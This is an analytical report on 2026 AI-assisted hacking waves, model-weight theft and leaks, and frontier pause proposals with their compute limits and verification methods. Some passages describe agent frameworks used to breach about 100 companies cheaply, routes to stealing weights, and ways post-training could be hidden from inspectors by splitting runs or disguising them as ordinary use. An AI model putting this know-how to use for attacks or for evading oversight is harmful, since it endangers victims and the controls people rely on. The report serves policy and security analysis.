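The size of the rise is uncertain. Some companies counted requests for help, and a victim that one company turns away will call another, so the same breach can be counted several times. Wiz's threefold rise in requests and GuidePoint's fivefold rise in calls may be inflated for this reason. Counts of incidents that a company handled could be too low, because a company at full capacity can't take on more. These companies also sell protection against hackers, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate the rise, although Sophos and Huntress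 had the same incentive and reported no increase.

Part of the rise may be seasonal. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), a consultant says that ransomware gangs had just returned from a summer lull. Comparisons with October 2025 account for this seasonal pattern, but Cisco's comparison with the 2026 average does not. Rapid7 describes its increase as part of a climb that lasted all year, so the climb began well before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

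Reliable figures for losses are scarcer, because most victims never publish what an attack cost them. The $6 billion theft from Binance is by far the largest single loss in these accounts, but Reuters gives no evidence that the thieves used AI, and Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being hacked. At the coding platform OpenCode, attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, up to $1,700 in some cases.

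Attacks continued in November. The British prime minister said that hackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and Canada's government said that AI attacks had hit its systems (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

Few of the reports identify which models the attackers used. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks blames open-weight models near the frontier, combined with free frameworks such as Artex and Cairn. The AI agents in these frameworks share what they learn and change tactics when something fails. The FBI found that some attackers using Artex gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex against more than 200 organizations in 11 days in October.

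In the best-documented campaign, which began on September 25, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker didn't need GLM-5.3. Forlini reports that they spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code, or roughly $50 per breach. Better frameworks and cheaper models may explain as much of the autumn's rise in hacking as the spread of Mythos-level ability.

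A frontier pause that began in April would therefore have left attackers with much of what they used in October, including frameworks, stolen passwords and the models already on sale. Z.ai could also have attempted the post-training that produced GLM-5.3, although it might have lacked useful outputs from newer closed models. Defenders would still have had Mythos Preview, and they would still have had a long list of flaws to fix.

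Defenders were under pressure largely because they had too few people. At Palo Alto Networks, investigations that one consultant could once handle now take teams of five to 20. Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. Attackers ran short of staff too. When an American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity.

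### The April warnings and Lambert's reply

In April, Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be severe if capabilities like those of Mythos spread beyond responsible users. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) forecast that attackers would increasingly use flaws that were known but not yet patched, and that the risk of large-scale disruption and data breaches would rise.

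In an early autumn essay, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert expected a clear increase in incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. Lambert's main evidence was that no new harm was visible after GLM-5.3's release.

On October 30, after Black October, Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability, and admitted the earlier essay should have been more specific about what "fine" meant.

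Evidence to the end of November fits Lambert's prediction of more incidents without a sudden change somewhat better than it fits Wiblin's. Most of the companies Reuters surveyed saw a sharp rise in October, but Sophos and Huntress saw none. Severe incidents stayed level at Rapid7, while Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam reported that incidents or critical cases rose by around two-thirds. The attacks on PHP fit Chmura's forecast, though CISA's list did not show attackers using an unusual number of flaws.

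In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicted that criminals would run teams of hacking agents and check on them only occasionally. The campaign against 1,200 websites worked much like this, although Saxe expected attackers to rely on privately run models and this hacker also used Claude.

Hacking ability spread faster than forecast. Sivesind reports that in May, Amodei estimated defenders had perhaps six to 12 months before similar offensive capability became widely available. GLM-5.3's weights appeared about three and a half months later.

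None of this tests Lambert's claim about April. If Mythos's weights had leaked then, attackers would have had the model before Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox flaws and before maintainers received most of Anthropic's reports. GLM-5.3 reached attackers after about 20 weeks of repairs, so a fairly quiet September may mean that the head start worked. The rise in October doesn't show that it failed, because we don't know what would have happened without Project Glasswing.

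## Stolen and leaked models

Project Glasswing's 20-week head start depended on attackers not getting hold of Mythos Preview itself. Anyone who stole its weights in April would have had the same model as Glasswing's members, without waiting for an open-weight developer to match it. If the thief had then published the weights, any attacker could have obtained the model.

### How a closed capability gets out

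The research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as attacking outdated software or finding an extra copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others include bribery, blackmail, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Some require only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Protecting against one method does little to stop the others, so a company could fix every flaw in its software and still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

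RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed on the remedy. Some thought a developer could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Outsiders can also use a closed model without stealing it, by misusing the access of a customer, contractor or tester. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms used its models without bioweapon filters for 11 months. That was an oversight, not a theft, and a developer can withdraw access, which it can't do with a stolen file. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security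 practices.

Methods can also leak, and they are harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a method may exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to give away in a casual conversation. A stolen method can improve every model its new owner trains, but only if the owner has enough chips, data and skilled engineers.

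Methods for post-training and running models are an exception, because a small team could cheaply use them to strengthen a model it has downloaded. Leaked software can help in a similar way. Digital Applied reports that the leaked source code for one of Anthropic's coding tools spread across GitHub within hours. Distillation, which RAND also lists, requires no break-in.

### What a thief still needs

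Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Running the model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that it would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attack on its simulated corporate network would cost less than $500. A current frontier model may cost more to run than the models RAND had in mind, but probably not enough to stop a serious criminal group.

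For a thief, getting the chips discreetly may be harder than paying for them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, whose owners might notice a stolen model. A state can avoid that risk by using its own data centers, and it has good reason to keep the theft secret so that the developer doesn't investigate and rivals don't get a copy. A hospital worried about ransomware therefore has less to fear from a secret theft by a state than from a public leak, after which volunteers would probably adapt the model to run on cheaper machines.

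A thief could remove most of a model's safeguards and train it further for hacking, as could anyone with a downloaded model. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the loss of safeguards as a reason to protect weights.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should usually stop. The table lists only a few of the measures, and each level requires everything in the levels below it.

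| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
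| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is mainly how much a state wants the model. SL4 should stop operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 should also stop the handful that the state cares about most. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

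Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to RAND's levels in their safety policies. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Security Level 2+ as its standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that document, explains that this means SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. That is close to the aim of SL3.

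Anthropic uses its own scale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is keeping its ASL-3 protections for its models and now requires security against insiders. It recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole. As these reviewers describe them, neither policy includes a commitment to keep out a determined state.

These are targets, and outsiders have little way to check whether the companies meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The companies are also still revising their defenses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's notes on the company's report, identifies offensive hacking as the biggest cause of changes to the report, including changes to its appendix on weight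 security. The top security level is still being defined, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers only a first revision of its detailed requirements.

### Leaks and break-ins so far

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and by early March someone had posted them online. RAND writes that models among the most capable of their time had leaked irreversibly at least once and arguably twice, citing LLaMA and a later model from the French developer Mistral. Within months Meta released LLaMA's successor for anyone to download, so the LLaMA leak made little lasting difference to what attackers could get.

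Anthropic lost control of Mythos Preview in a more limited way in April 2026, when a small group began using it without permission. The members shared a private Discord channel about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how the group used the contractor's access and guessed the model's online location. They based the guess on Anthropic's naming habits, which they knew from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had broken into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool.

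The group had used Mythos Preview continuously since its release and still had access when Fortune (2026) covered the story on April 23. The group reportedly stuck to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. SC Media reports that the group also tried other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems. None of these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights.

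If the group had been criminals, defenders would have had almost no head start over them, instead of 20 weeks. But Anthropic could still have cut off their access once it found them.

In the next case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports the Justice Department's account. OpenAI staff found the device around September 30, plugged into the back of a television and concealed in toilet paper. They concluded that it had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say security staff later found a similar device in the engineer's bag. The engineer's defense has asked the public to withhold judgment.

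Officials believe a listening device found in an OpenAI conference room was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the allegation is true, this was an attempt to steal the kind of information that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say is very hard to protect, and stronger security around the weights would not have prevented it.

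Later that month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in third-party business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

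Cathedral did not reach the model weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic. But 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the Slack messages included discussions of advanced AI models, so an intruder could have learned something useful without reaching the weights.

Cathedral, which sells security tools to the US government, argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced developers. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post, thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers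 better. The direct attack failed, which is some reassurance about the security of the model weights, but it lasted only days, and a state could keep trying for years.

All four cases depended on people or companies that already had some access, or allegedly did. The 2026 cases involved no known theft of weights, but that is weak evidence that none took place. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

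### What a pause changes

Suppose someone steals the best closed model on the day a pause begins. Under the round-number assumptions used earlier, open-weight developers match the stolen model after six months, with or without a pause, so the thief's advantage over people who download models for free lasts six months. It lasts longer only if the pause slows open-weight developers. If they work at half speed, for example, it lasts a year.

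A pause increases a thief's gain relative to defenders, who would otherwise soon move on to better models. During the pause, the thief stays level with them. A state outside the agreement could also train the stolen model further and pass the frozen frontier sooner. Both give states reason to try harder to steal a frozen model. But a pause also limits how capable a stolen model can be, whereas without one a thief who succeeds a year later gets a much stronger model.

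A pause also makes slow theft more worthwhile. Suppose a developer sets SL4's hardware limit at 10 gigabytes a day. Copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days, by which time open-weight developers would normally have matched it. If the pause halved their speed, the thief would still have a better model than the free ones for about five months. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are effective and whether developers can use them without severely restricting legitimate work.

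The chance of theft also adds up over time. To use invented numbers, if the frozen model has a 2% chance of being stolen each month, the chance over a two-year pause is about 38%. If the developer keeps improving its security so that the monthly chance halves every six months, the total falls to about 20%. More than half of that risk comes in the first six months, so the total depends heavily on how good the security is when the pause begins.

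A pause should make such improvements easier. RAND lists five settings in which developers have to protect models: training, research, internal use, public service and customers' own computers. With no stronger models in training, developers would have fewer new weights to protect and fewer outside testers to supervise. They would also no longer be racing to release the next model, so they might accept measures that slow their researchers down, which were among the most controversial in RAND's interviews. But some of the strictest measures could take years, so a six-month pause would be too short to finish them.

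Attackers would keep improving during a pause. They could use better open-weight models and better software to search a developer's suppliers for a way in, much as Cathedral's agents did. A developer that didn't improve its defenses would become easier to steal from.

Unreleased models add another risk, because a stolen one could put attackers ahead of defenders. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Developers could not build stronger models of this kind during a pause, but they would have to guard any they already had throughout the pause.

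Stolen methods would probably keep their value for longer during a pause. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a method's value depends partly on how soon something better replaces it and how soon others discover it independently. Both would probably take longer if the leading developers stopped their research, which would make stolen methods more useful to developers outside the agreement. The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is sharing each method only with the staff who need it. That would protect new ideas better than old ones, because researchers who left a paused company would still know the methods they had worked on.

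## What pause proposals say about open weights and post-training

Better security can protect a frozen model from thieves, but it can't stop another developer from publishing weights. Whether published models keep improving during a pause depends on what the pause covers. It could limit training new models, post-training existing ones, releasing weights, or using models that people have already downloaded. Only one of the main proposals sets a numerical limit on post-training, and none bans the release or use of open weights.

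### The 2023 letter and the draft treaty

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to make existing systems safer and more accurate, which is largely done in post-training. They proposed no limit on releasing weights. No leading laboratory stopped. In the September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers.

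The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is much more detailed. It measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a training run takes.

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, nobody may train a new model. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP**, nobody may post-train an existing model. Any further training of a model built before the agreement counts as post-training.
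- **Between 10²² FLOP and those limits**, a developer must submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve the run.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, a developer needs no approval.

As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with published weights, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. The 15 articles of their draft contain no rule on publishing weights, though an appendix of preparatory steps suggests that the United States and China develop standards for open-weight models to address the risk of biological and similar weapons. Inspectors could perhaps refuse to approve a training run unless the developer kept the resulting model private, but the draft does not require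 this.

The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, including post-training. Its definition of those methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so attackers and defenders could presumably keep improving their harnesses. But the commentary would extend the ban to advances in the algorithms used to run models, and it isn't clear how much harness work that would cover.

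Other proposals focus on large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any run above a critical threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count only the original training or also the computation for post-training and for running the model. If post-training doesn't count, a developer could repeat Z.ai's step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without breaking the rule.

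### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics, beyond saying that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down.

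*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 statement by employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted mechanisms for future use and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request includes no compute limit, no duration and no rule for open-weight models.

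A limit on open weights would have divided the industry. Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though it wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would restrict a developer's use of its own model in research,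 but would not by itself stop the developer from giving defenders access in the meantime.

OpenAI is the only developer discussed here that paused training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face intrusion and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

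OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI later confirmed that it kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold for more than two weeks. Reinforcement learning on an existing model is post-training, so OpenAI paused a kind of work that most pause proposals don't mention.

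Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was the first frontier laboratory to commit to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Neither company was stopping development altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

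| | Limit on new training | Limit on post-training | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Nothing more powerful than GPT-4 | None stated | At least six months |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | No end date |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None yet | None yet | None given |
| Amodei | Slower progress, with government power to block risky runs | No separate limit | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
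| OpenAI's own pause | Some frontier training | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs |

### Which proposals could cost defenders their lead

Critics fear that defenders would lose their lead during a pause. That would happen only if the leading developers stopped improving their models, open-weight developers continued, and the pause lasted long enough to matter, given that open-weight models lag by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability.

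OpenAI's two-week pause was too short to reduce defenders' head start by much. Even if every other frontier company had also stopped and open-weight developers had kept advancing at full speed, it would have shortened that head start by at most two weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, four days before OpenAI reported that its largest run was still on hold, but GLM-5.3 would have appeared without the pause, and defenders still had Mythos.

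A single wait of 60 to 90 days would also leave most of the lag in place, but Amodei's rule would apply each time a much stronger model appeared. Suppose frontier developers normally produce such a model every six months, and each wait delays the next model by its full length. Open-weight developers working at their normal speed would gain two to three months per generation and close a six-month lag in two or three generations, or about 18 to 24 months. This is close to a worst case, because frontier developers could continue some research during the wait using human researchers and older models, and open-weight developers would probably slow down too if they had fewer new models to copy.

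If open-weight developers kept working during a six-month pause, the length proposed in the 2023 letter, they could close most or all of today's lag behind the frontier. In 2023, a pause of that length would have ended long before they caught up, since they took about 14 months to match GPT-4.

Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades, which is more than long enough for defenders to lose their lead. But their draft agreement would bind open-weight developers as well as closed ones, and it would restrict both post-training and the research behind it. Under this agreement, defenders would lose their lead only if attackers or their suppliers made progress that it failed to prevent, through small permitted training runs, better harnesses, secret training, or work in countries that had not joined.

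A rule that does not cover post-training helps attackers only if the developers that supply defenders cannot post-train too. If all the leading developers stop training larger models but may still post-train the ones they have, Anthropic and OpenAI can do what Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, starting from stronger models and with more chips.

Proposals that bind only American companies, such as the pause Senator Sanders demanded from three of them, are the most likely to make defenders lose their lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they use this to argue for including China.

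### Why post-training is hard to limit

Because post-training takes so little compute, a compute limit may miss much of it. A standard rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, and many large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token (an illustrative figure), Scher and colleagues' monitoring would begin at about 42 billion tokens and their ban at about 420 billion.

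Those limits would cover only some distillation. Lambert roughly estimates that the exchanges Anthropic traced to MiniMax contained about 130 billion tokens. Training this model on all of them would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so a developer would need the inspectors' approval but would stay well below the banned level. Training it on the 1.5 billion tokens in DeepSeek's traffic would take less than 4% of the computation that triggers monitoring. These figures are for a single pass through the tokens and exclude the computation a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning, which could be large. The draft limits each run, and its definitions don't specify whether several runs on the same model count together toward the limits.

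A fixed limit also becomes looser as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a developer two years from now could achieve with 10²³ FLOP what would take nine times as much today. The draft lets its technical body lower the limits, and it restricts research partly to slow this decline. Barnett thinks governments would probably need such restrictions for any halt longer than a few months.

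Limits on the number of chips help less than limits on total computation. Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data center chips. By their figures, 16 of these chips take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate the chips would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so computing speed alone would not stop a patient team with an unregistered cluster. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the weights of the largest open models already take up about a terabyte and ordinary training needs several times that much.

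Developers can also spread post-training over many small clusters more easily than the original training. Rahman (2026) notes this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, while recommending a stricter registration rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run this way to splitting up bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. No single cloud company would see the whole run, so the companies would have to share information to notice it.

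Post-training can also look like ordinary use. During reinforcement learning, a model may spend much of its time attempting tasks, which involves the same calculations as answering customers' requests. The work counts as training because the model's weights are updated. Inspectors would find post-training hard to recognize from the outside, especially in a data center that also serves customers. Evidence of post-training also does not reveal its purpose, since a hospital or a bank may have good reasons to post-train a model.

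### How inspectors would check, and where each method fails

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international limits on AI. It divides enforcement into preventing misuse of chips at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. According to the paper, the Compute Pause Button includes no method for finding hidden chips.

| Method | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
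|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Large data centers | Sites below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s |
| Sales and ownership records | Who bought most AI chips | Smuggled chips and those with no known owner |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips already sold |
| Inspectors, cameras and network measurements | Activity at declared sites | Training that looks like ordinary use |
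| Monitoring built into chips | Activity at a distance | Probably two to five years from being secure enough |
| Rerunning declared work | False declarations | Work that nobody declared |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Small teams and closed state programs |

As dangerous training comes to need less hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably find only sites more than 600 times as large as the smallest that Scher and colleagues want to register. To find smaller sites, investigators would depend mostly on records and informants. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner. An intelligence agency could presumably find more of them than public researchers have.

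Tracking new chips should be much easier, because TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the most advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines they require. But tracking new chips would do nothing about the ones already in use.

Scher and colleagues suggest slow network connections between chips at declared sites. Training usually moves far more data between chips than running a model does, so chips with slow connections could still run models for customers but not train large ones. This should work well against the training of new frontier models, but probably less well against reinforcement learning, much of which consists of running the model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. That would prevent secret post-training, but it would also take away tools that defenders use.

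None of these methods can undo a release. Barnett explains that nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A frontier model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run. If an openly released model were dangerous enough to forbid, governments would have to monitor even small clusters for its use, which Barnett thinks could be effectively impossible. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

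The weakness of these methods matters less for the developers that have improved open-weight models most, such as Z.ai and Moonshot. These are well-known companies that rely on large numbers of data center chips. If China joined an agreement, inspectors would know which companies to inspect, and the companies could hardly hide a major project from the Chinese government. Criminals who remove a model's safeguards or train it on a narrow task are much harder to catch. They could make a downloaded model more dangerous, but they are unlikely to produce an advance like GLM-5.3 on a small hidden cluster.

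### Chinese participation

An agreement without China would leave out the developers of most of the best open-weight models. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement therefore gives the United States and China equal power. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body. Members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

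China's possible reasons for joining a pause depend on the proposal. Scher and colleagues admit that their halt would give up the American lead, which could make it attractive to the Chinese government. Amodei wants to preserve that lead and keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation on safety. Under his approach, China would be slowing down while still behind, so it would probably ask for something in return. American defenders would have better models if the approach works, but open-weight developers would be free to close the gap if China refuses.

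Verification is an obstacle under either approach. The United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors into data centers, possibly including military ones. Barnett thinks neither government would accept this today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. The inspections would need to cover post-training as well as new models. Otherwise China could comply fully while Z.ai kept improving the hacking ability of its existing models.

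Talks between the two governments are far from that point. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, steps that Amodei welcomed. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, both countries should keep AI under human control.

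The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the written statements released after the talks did not include this agreement. None of the publicly announced points limits training, post-training or the release of weights.

Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path to their agreement. The second stage includes secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of major training runs. The two governments have announced a channel for incidents but not the reports or the advance notice. Negotiations on limits to training and post-training would begin in the third stage.

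## Policies that limit further spread

Even without an agreement, governments and developers have some influence over when a model's weights come out, what knowledge it contains by then, who can run it, and how hard the next one is to build. Rules for hosting sites and cloud companies could make it harder to use copies that people have already downloaded, but the other measures can only slow or weaken future models.

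### Holding back the weights

In August 2026 Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's weights private for two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company planned. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, while selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments. The company published the weights on August 28, according to the German news report *GLM-5.3*.

The work on safeguards had limited value because, as Z.ai acknowledged, the company could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Early access for security partners was more useful, but two weeks is very short. Mozilla typically publishes a Firefox fix 19 days before users receive it, so a flaw that a partner reported on the first day could easily have remained unpatched for users when the weights came out. Landolt and colleagues estimate the best head start for the step from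 Opus 4.6 to Mythos at 12 to 24 weeks, six to 12 times Z.ai's delay.

Z.ai had also begun looking for flaws before the delay. On the day it announced GLM-5.3, it said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, according to Axios. Some were in the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But Project Glasswing's experience suggests that fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them.

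A long delay would put a developer acting alone at a competitive disadvantage. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4, 12 days later. If one company waited six months while its rivals waited two weeks, the rivals would have overtaken its model by the time it published the weights, and attackers would use the rivals' models instead. Delays long enough to help defenders therefore probably require a rule that covers all the leading open-weight developers.

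### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology. They filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
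2. In the full version of the filter, a small AI model read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did much worse than the others on questions about dual-use biology and about as well on other subjects.

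Models trained on filtered data resisted retraining far better than models whose safeguards were added after training. O'Brien and colleagues retrained these models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps, and the filtering remained effective. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This is still a small attack, since it took about 17 hours on two data center chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The harmless biology, chemistry and hacking material used in tests like theirs cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to get.

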